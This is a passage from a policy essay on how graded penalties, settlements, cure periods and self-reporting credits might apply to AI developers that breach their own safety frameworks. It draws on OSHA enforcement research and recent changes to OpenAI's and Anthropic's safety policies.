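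OSHA has a good reason to bargain, because it cannot order an employer to fix a contested hazard immediately and a discount may be the quickest way to get it fixed. McCluskey and colleagues argue that OSHA gives away too much. They describe the death of Russell Walker, a 29-year-old machine operator who became entangled in an unguarded drive shaft at Horn Packaging in Massachusetts in 2011. A few days earlier, a technician had told the chief executive that the machine lacked its proper guards, but the chief executive ordered production to restart. OSHA cited the company for one willful and 11 serious violations, then cut the penalty by 40 percent in an informal settlement, from $130,300 to $78,180.

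National figures on how often OSHA reclassifies willful citations are hard to find, but penalty reductions show how common concessions are. According to Safety+Health's *OIG questions OSHA’s penalty reductions*, an audit of nearly 50,000 inspections between July 2007 and June 2009 found that OSHA had reduced $523.5 million in penalties by about $351 million, or two-thirds. Much of that reduction came from routine discounts for small employers rather than bargaining. But the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) also estimated that area directors had not documented their reasons for 49 percent of the reductions in informal settlements.

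Employers who care more about the label than the money can ask for an "unclassified" citation, which keeps the violation and the penalty but drops the word "willful" or "repeat." Under an older OSHA manual, an employer could get one by paying all or almost all of the proposed penalty and making "significant concessions," according to EHS Today's *OSHA Enforcement Chief*. OSHA's current manual calls these settlements Section 17 settlements, after the penalty section of the act, and requires the national office to approve them.

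An employer may accept that trade because the label can lead it to lose contracts and can make its next penalty larger. Under the penalty chapter of OSHA's manual, the area director may withhold every discount from an employer that has had a willful or repeat violation related to a death in the past five years. For the 60-employee company with the unguarded platform, losing the discounts would raise the penalty from $4,784 to $11,823.

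Relias Media's *‘Unclassified’ penalties could be dangerous* describes a contractor that accepted a $700,000 penalty for a scaffolding violation that OSHA first called willful and then left unclassified. Within about a year, one of the contractor's workers died while removing lead paint at a naval station in Maine, and OSHA alleged willful and repeat scaffolding violations. Matthew Carmel, a former OSHA employee whose firm analyzed inspection records, thought a tougher classification might have kept the contractor from getting the job and prevented the death. That is speculation, but the government was less likely to notice a willful violation once it was no longer labeled willful.

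The case also suggests that dropping a violation's label does not necessarily protect an employer from a later repeat citation. Under *Potlatch*, a repeat citation depends on whether an earlier, similar violation became final, not on its class. A willful violation reclassified as serious still counts, and an unclassified one should too unless the settlement provides otherwise, but a withdrawn citation does not. A pending House bill would go further than OSHA's approval rule, judging by a section heading listed on Congress.wiki, "Prohibition on unclassified citations."

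Labels would matter even more in AI settlements. A developer with billions in revenue would hardly notice a $1 million penalty, but a finding that it knowingly broke its safety framework could alarm customers, investors and regulators in other countries. It might pay the maximum to keep the word "knowing" out of the record. The attorney general could accept that trade when the evidence of knowledge was weak, but should insist that the settlement describe the breach and count as a prior violation in any later case. AI settlements could also usefully copy OSHA's corporate-wide settlements, in which the employer formally recognizes the hazard and agrees to look for it at every site it controls. A developer could agree to check all its models for the same missing safeguard.

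### Whether to give developers time to fix a breach

A cure period works like a settlement offer written into the statute, letting a company avoid a penalty by fixing the violation in time. California's dropped penalty tiers would have allowed one only for a first violation in the lowest tier, and OSHA limits its 15 percent penalty reduction for quick fixes in much the same way. Neither system rewards a fast correction by companies that acted deliberately or created the gravest dangers.

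The best argument for a cure period is that many framework duties are unclear. A developer that misread its own document in good faith would learn the state's interpretation from the notice and could comply without a lawsuit over the meaning of one table. The state would get a missing report in weeks rather than years and could save its lawyers for worse cases. Because the first enforcement actions will have no precedents, a simple way to correct small errors would also spare courts from setting penalties for them.

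But a company that expects to be able to correct a breach without penalty has less reason to check its work before anyone complains. The state also has to discover the breach first, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company. If the law had let developers cure any breach within 30 days of notice, the developer that gained $160 million by releasing a model four weeks early without its outside test could have waited for the attorney general's letter, finished the test and kept the money. The dropped California text allowed no cure for knowing violations, but the state would have had to prove that the developer knew.

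McCluskey and colleagues propose two limits on OSHA's settlements. OSHA could not discount a proposed penalty that was smaller than what the employer saved by breaking the rule, and settlements would have to require employers to do more than comply. An AI law could likewise refuse to let a developer cure a breach it profited from, and require any other developer in breach to explain what went wrong and check its earlier releases for the same error.

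The law would also need to define a cure. Otherwise, a developer that skipped a promised test could "correct" the breach by deleting the promise from its framework and publishing a justification. The developer should have to run the test on the model it released, and withdraw the model or add safeguards if the result is bad. Curing a breach should also use up the developer's one chance to avoid a penalty by correcting a breach. If it didn't, a developer could miss the same test on every model and cure each breach as though it were the first.

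## Whether graded penalties change behavior

Cure periods and settlement discounts work only if developers care about the penalties they avoid. Legislators who grade penalties also expect companies to take the most care over the breaches that carry the largest penalties. Workplace research gives fairly good evidence that inspections, and publicity about large fines, make workplaces safer. But none of the main studies isolates the effect of classifying a violation as willful or repeat.

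Graded penalties could also change AI developers' behavior for the worse. Developers could promise less in their safety frameworks to avoid being penalized for breaking them. They could also investigate less if the penalty depends on what they knew.

### Inspections, fines and publicity

The effect of an inspection is hard to measure because agencies often inspect workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. Those workplaces already differ from others, and many would have improved without an inspection. Ordinary comparisons can therefore be highly inaccurate, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014).

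California's workplace-safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces the agency chose with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a House committee. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

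Random selection makes this the best evidence that enforcement itself prevents injuries. But the agency randomly assigned inspections, not fines, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a visit from the effects of any citations and penalties that followed.

Other studies suggest that the penalties matter. Haviland and colleagues (2012) studied Pennsylvania manufacturers from 1998 to 2005 and found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19 to 24 percent a year over the next two years. Inspections without penalties had no such effect. But employers weren't fined at random, so those that were fined may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers also found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, which are the closest in size to large AI developers.

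In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, Tompa and colleagues (2016) reviewed 43 studies, selected from nearly 12,000 citations, and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries or improve compliance. They covered research published up to June 2013, according to Safety+Health's *Government inspections and fines lead to safer workplaces, researchers claim*. They therefore had no evidence on the effects of the 78 percent increase in OSHA's maximum penalties in 2016.

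Reviewers for Cochrane, an organization that assesses health research, were more doubtful in 2013. They found that enforcement reduced injuries in the long term but not the short term, and they rated the evidence as low or very low quality, according to Public Health Law Research.

In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers with large fines. The policy required one whenever the fine reached $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Employers fined just above this cutoff are much like those fined just below it, except that they get a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces. Those workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries, and OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

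The $40,000 cutoff for press releases applied to the total fine, whatever the class of violation. The maximum fine for a serious violation was then $7,000, so to reach the cutoff a case needed either at least six serious violations or one willful or repeat violation with a large enough fine. Many of the press releases probably mentioned willful or repeat violations, but Johnson's comparison doesn't show whether readers cared about those words or only about the dollar figure.

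The best evidence supports inspections, which California's AI act lacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An AI law with finely graded penalties but no inspections would rely on the part of the workplace-safety system that researchers have tested least.

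Publicity might work well on AI developers because there are so few of them that each would hear about a penalty against any other. Johnson found signs that employers improve to avoid costly reactions from their workers, and a skilled AI researcher who objects to a company's conduct can usually find another job. But large AI companies already get a lot of bad press, and one more story may not change much.

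### Expected penalties and unclear rules

In the simplest economic model, a company that cares only about profit breaks a rule whenever it expects to gain more than the fine multiplied by its chance of having to pay. If it has a 10 percent chance of paying a $1 million fine, it breaks the rule for any expected gain above $100,000. The traditional remedy is to set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If a breach does $1 million of harm and one violator in ten pays, the fine should be $10 million.

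This works when everyone knows what the rule requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, showed that it can go wrong when a company must guess where a court will draw the line. Call the company's level of risk *x*. The expected harm to others is *L(x)*, and *F(x)* is the chance that a court will find the risk too high and make the company pay for all the harm. Let *x\** be the level that is best for society as a whole. At that level, taking slightly more risk changes the company's expected profit by:

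[1 − *F(x\*)*] *L′(x\*)* − *F′(x\*)* *L(x\*)*

The prime marks denote the rate at which a quantity rises with risk. The first half of the formula is positive because a company that may escape liability can ignore part of the extra harm. The second half is negative because more risk raises the chance of having to pay for all the harm. The company takes too much risk if the first half outweighs the second, and is too cautious if the second outweighs the first.

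An invented example shows both effects with a fixed fine. A developer must test a new model "adequately" but doesn't know how much testing a judge will expect. Each week of testing costs it $4 million in delay. The table shows society's cost (delay plus expected harm) and, for three sizes of fine, the developer's cost (delay plus expected fine). Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the lowest in each column is in bold.

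| Weeks of testing | Society's cost | Chance of a fine | Developer's cost, $10 million fine | $30 million fine | $100 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 90% | **9** | 27 | 90 |
| 1 | 32 | 60% | 10 | 22 | 64 |
| 2 | 27 | 35% | 11.5 | 18.5 | 43 |
| 3 | **25** | 15% | 13.5 | **16.5** | 27 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 5% | 16.5 | 17.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 29 | 0% | 20 | 20 | **20** |

Three weeks of testing is best for society. The developer does no testing if the fine is $10 million and five weeks if it is $100 million. Only the fine between these two leads it to test for three weeks.

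The traditional formula, which divides expected harm by the chance of a fine, would set the fine too high. After three weeks of testing, expected harm is $13 million and the chance of a fine is 15 percent, so the fine would be about $87 million and the developer would test for five weeks. Calfee and Craswell instead divide the *change* in expected harm by the *change* in the chance of a fine. The third week of testing cuts expected harm by $6 million and the chance of a fine by 20 percentage points, which gives a fine of $30 million.

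A legislator could reasonably choose to err toward two extra weeks of testing when the danger is a catastrophe. No regulator could fill in this table for a real model, but under an unclear standard the fine can still be too high as well as too low.

The paper also suggests a way to reduce the risk that too high a fine will make companies overcautious. Much of the pressure toward overcaution comes from the size of the penalty for a slight violation. If a company pays almost nothing for barely missing the standard, and the penalty grows with the extra harm, it has no reason to be overcautious. It may still take too little care because it may escape punishment, but multiplying the penalty can correct for that. Under this approach, an AI developer would owe little if it ran a slightly weaker test than a court thought adequate, and much more if it ran only a token test.

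### Why a large jump suits a clear breach

The economics of uncertain standards might seem to count against OSHA's tenfold jump for willful and repeat violations.

Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) explains when a penalty should jump. A price, in Cooter's terms, is what someone pays for doing something permitted, and it should match the harm. A sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden, and it jumps as soon as someone breaks the rule. Officials should set a price and let people decide if they can measure the harm but don't know how people ought to behave, and set a sanction if they know what behavior they want. A sanction can be far larger than the harm without doing damage, because anyone can avoid it by following the rule.

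That last condition fits willful violations well. A company that knows its framework requires an outside test, and knows it hasn't done one, can be certain of avoiding the penalty by running the test, so a very large fine won't make it overcautious. The same is true of a repeat violation after a final order, because the company learned from the first case what it had done wrong. A developer that misjudged what "sufficiently minimized" means had no such certainty about how to comply, so its penalty should work more like a price.

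An AI law could keep OSHA's jump in penalties for willful and repeat breaches and use a sliding scale for the rest. But it would need to define "willful" strictly. If the term included negligence, as it does in Florida's consumer law, companies that had merely misjudged would face the higher penalties too.

Cooter assumes that the government sets the standard. A developer that writes its own framework can also avoid the sanction by loosening the standard.

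### The price of a promise

A penalty for breaking promises also raises the expected cost of making them. Suppose a developer thinks promising an outside test is worth $10 million because customers and job candidates will trust the company more. It intends to keep the promise but expects a 5 percent chance of breaking it by accident and having to pay the penalty.

With a flat $1 million penalty, the promise adds an expected cost of $50,000, which a developer can easily accept. A flat $300 million penalty raises that to $15 million, and the developer would do better to delete the promise. If legislators raised California's cap enough for large companies to notice, developers could therefore respond by promising less in their frameworks.

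Grading by state of mind removes much of this problem. If the penalty were $300 million for a knowing breach and $3 million for an accidental one, the honest developer's expected cost would fall to $150,000, and it would keep the promise in its framework. Only a developer that wanted the option of knowingly breaking its promise would have a strong reason to delete it, and the public would lose less from that deletion because the promise was never reliable. This is the best argument for graded penalties over a single high cap.

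The effect of graded penalties depends on whether developers trust the courts to tell the two kinds of breach apart. A worried legal department may still delete the commitment from the framework.

Frameworks were also vague before the penalties existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

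The study's scoring involved judgment, and a company may do more than it writes down. But the study appeared in December 2025, before California's penalties took effect, so fear of those penalties can't explain most of what it found. Companies already had commercial and technical reasons to stay flexible, and penalties add another.

### A second document for the law

Since California's act became law in September 2025, two leading developers have separated the framework they offer the state from the one that describes their own safety policy.

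OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, saying that it explains how the company's practices "align with emerging legal requirements." In the framework, OpenAI says it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and names it as the framework that California's act requires. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond the law.

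The two documents describe some dangers in nearly the same words, but OpenAI makes different promises about them in each. In the Preparedness Framework, High cyber capability triggers a list of safeguards, including the misalignment safeguards at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The legal framework calls a similar level of ability Tier 2 and lists no particular safeguards for it. There, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't define "acceptable." It says it "may" seek advice from outside experts. The legal framework also omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a model with Critical capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

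If only the legal framework binds OpenAI, the state could not bring the February case again over a later model. The state might argue that parts of the older Preparedness Framework are still binding. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices," and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. A judge could treat that appendix as part of the legal framework, though the case for including the rest is weaker.

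There is an innocent explanation for the split. The legal framework covers harmful manipulation because it has to satisfy European rules as well as California's. The laws also use computing thresholds and definitions of catastrophic risk that don't match OpenAI's own. Many companies in that position would write a separate compliance document. The law clearly caused OpenAI to write this one. Nothing OpenAI has said shows that it left out the specific safeguards to avoid penalties, though the effect on enforcement is the same whether or not it did.

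Anthropic published its compliance framework for California's AI safety law on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate, saying in a post that the policy would remain voluntary and would describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. In the same post, it praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition grew.

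### Anthropic's pause commitment

Two months later Anthropic publicly dropped its best-known commitment, made in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause developing or deploying a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

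The evidence suggests that Anthropic weakened this promise for reasons other than liability. In the policy, it cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might find it impossible to achieve the highest safeguards alone.

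The timing supports Anthropic's account, though companies don't always give their real reasons. Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's act became law. Legal liability is not among the many reasons he gives. Anthropic had also already put its legal commitments in a separate document, so it had little to gain under the act by weakening the voluntary one.

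Critics still saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was abandoning many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky had anticipated this kind of complaint. He said the company had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that it was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment.

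In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the revised policy but later viewed it more favorably. They noted that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on its models' risks, and they had doubted that it would ever really pause. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

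The episode suggests a limit on what penalties can do. If Anthropic's account is right, competition alone led it to drop a promise that carried no fine. A penalty might have made the company keep the promise longer, but it might also have made the company drop it sooner.

### Penalties for knowing

The other main objection concerns the penalty for knowledge. If a company pays more for what it knew, it may prefer not to know.

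The penalty tiers that California dropped could have discouraged testing. A developer that released a dangerous model without checking it would have faced a maximum penalty of $100,000, unless a court treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A developer that checked, found the danger and released the model anyway would have faced up to $1 million. If a company had already decided to release the model, testing could only have increased its possible penalty.

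A company that would act on a bad result would never owe the penalty for a knowing breach, because it would fix the problem. It may still be reluctant to look for problems, because fixing one could cost far more than any fine. Karnofsky describes something like this at Anthropic. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities," though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

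Karnofsky was defending a change he had led, but people inside developers rarely admit to this pressure. It came from the burden of the promised response, not from a fine. His admission is evidence that burdensome consequences can distort a company's judgment of its own models, but a $1 million penalty would probably have a much smaller effect.

Fear of penalties could also discourage staff from putting their concerns in writing, which would remove a check on careless changes as well as weaken enforcement. Karnofsky recalls that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, staff who proposed changes were often reminded that the company would have to explain them in the next update. People tend to make fewer careless changes when they know they must give reasons in writing.

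### Minimum content and advance notice

The most direct way to address thin frameworks is to set a statutory minimum for their content, so that a company can't avoid penalties by promising nothing. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) observes that California's developers currently have to say what they are doing but don't have to prove that it works.

The scores in Stelling and colleagues' study suggest beginning with governance, where the median company is furthest behind the best practices. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. In governance it would score 75 percent, while the median company scores 20. Seven of the twelve companies got no points for involving internal auditors, and most got none for having an executive in charge of risk. In risk analysis, the best practices together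 would score only 39 percent, which may mean that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

A legislature could therefore require developers to have an executive responsible for risk, an internal audit and a written decision before each release. Large penalties would suit breaches of these duties because the duties are clear, at least one company already promises something close to each, and a court can easily tell whether a developer has met them. The duties would not by themselves make a model safe, since an executive can approve a bad decision and an auditor can find that everyone followed a weak procedure.

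Specific technical requirements carry more risk. Karnofsky says Anthropic's old policy led it to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, perhaps at the expense of many smaller security improvements. He argues that when staff think a rule is unreasonable, they follow its letter and ignore its purpose. A statute would be even harder to correct than a company's policy.

Developers may resist minimum standards less than one might expect. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large, well-advised companies will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. OpenAI has called for mandatory national requirements, including common testing and independent assessments, and Anthropic has proposed minimum standards that could change as practices improve. Both would presumably prefer standards they already meet.

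California lets a developer change its framework first and publish the new version with its reasons up to 30 days later, and OpenAI promises to publish its changes and reasons within that period. If a developer had to publish a weaker framework 60 days before it took effect, the developer could not drop a safeguard the week before releasing a model without it. The law could also judge each model by the framework that was in force when its testing began. Changes that only strengthen a framework could take effect immediately.

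Requiring companies to give notice when they weaken a safety policy makes the change visible but does not prevent it. Anthropic announced its February change, explained it at length, received heavy criticism and went ahead. A notice rule limited to the framework required by law would not have applied to that change. To be of much use, the rule would have to cover any published safety policy that a company says it follows, and that might lead some companies to publish less.

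### Credit for reporting and penalties for not looking

A developer that finds its own breach will compare the cost of reporting it with the expected cost of staying silent. Suppose the fine is $1 million and the state has a 20 percent chance of discovering an unreported breach. Staying silent then costs $200,000 on average, so a developer that cares only about the fine will report the breach only if the fine for doing so is less than $200,000, a discount of more than 80 percent.

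OSHA's reductions for quick fixes and good faith are far smaller. They may be enough to motivate an employer that an inspector has already visited, but they would not lead employers to report hidden breaches. An AI law with few inspections would need a very large discount for self-reporting, or a way to make discovery more likely. If annual audits raised the chance of discovery to 60 percent, a discount of just over 40 percent would be enough.

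Even a full discount might not persuade a developer to report a breach if the report became public. Johnson's results suggest that employers fear publicity, and a developer that admits a breach may also invite private lawsuits. The state could keep the report confidential for a short time while the developer fixed the problem. Meanwhile, though, other developers would learn nothing from the case and users would not know about the danger. Confidentiality makes sense for a missed deadline or an incomplete test, but much less for a model that has escaped its developer's control. A discount should not cover a breach that executives planned and reported afterward, or they could treat the reduced fine as the price of an early release.

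Penalties for failing to investigate address a company's incentive to avoid learning about its own violations. If a developer skipped a required test or ignored a specific warning, the law could treat it as if it had known what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The developer in the example of California's tiers would then gain nothing by staying ignorant. Workplace law partly does this already. It accepts constructive knowledge, meaning what the employer could have learned with reasonable diligence, for serious violations, and plain indifference for willful ones.

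A judge can easily decide how hard a company should have looked for a danger when a framework or statute names the test, or when an employee has reported a particular flaw. This is much harder when nobody has described the danger. Most companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so a judge would have little accepted practice to compare a company with. A large fine for failing to imagine a new danger would bring back the problem of the unclear standard, and developers might protect themselves by running many tests of little value. The heavy penalty should apply only when a company skips a named test or ignores a specific warning.

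The law can protect records in a similar way, by making a missing record a breach in itself. OpenAI already promises in its legal framework to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. If it deployed a covered model without documenting this, California could seek a penalty for the omission without proving what anyone at the company knew.
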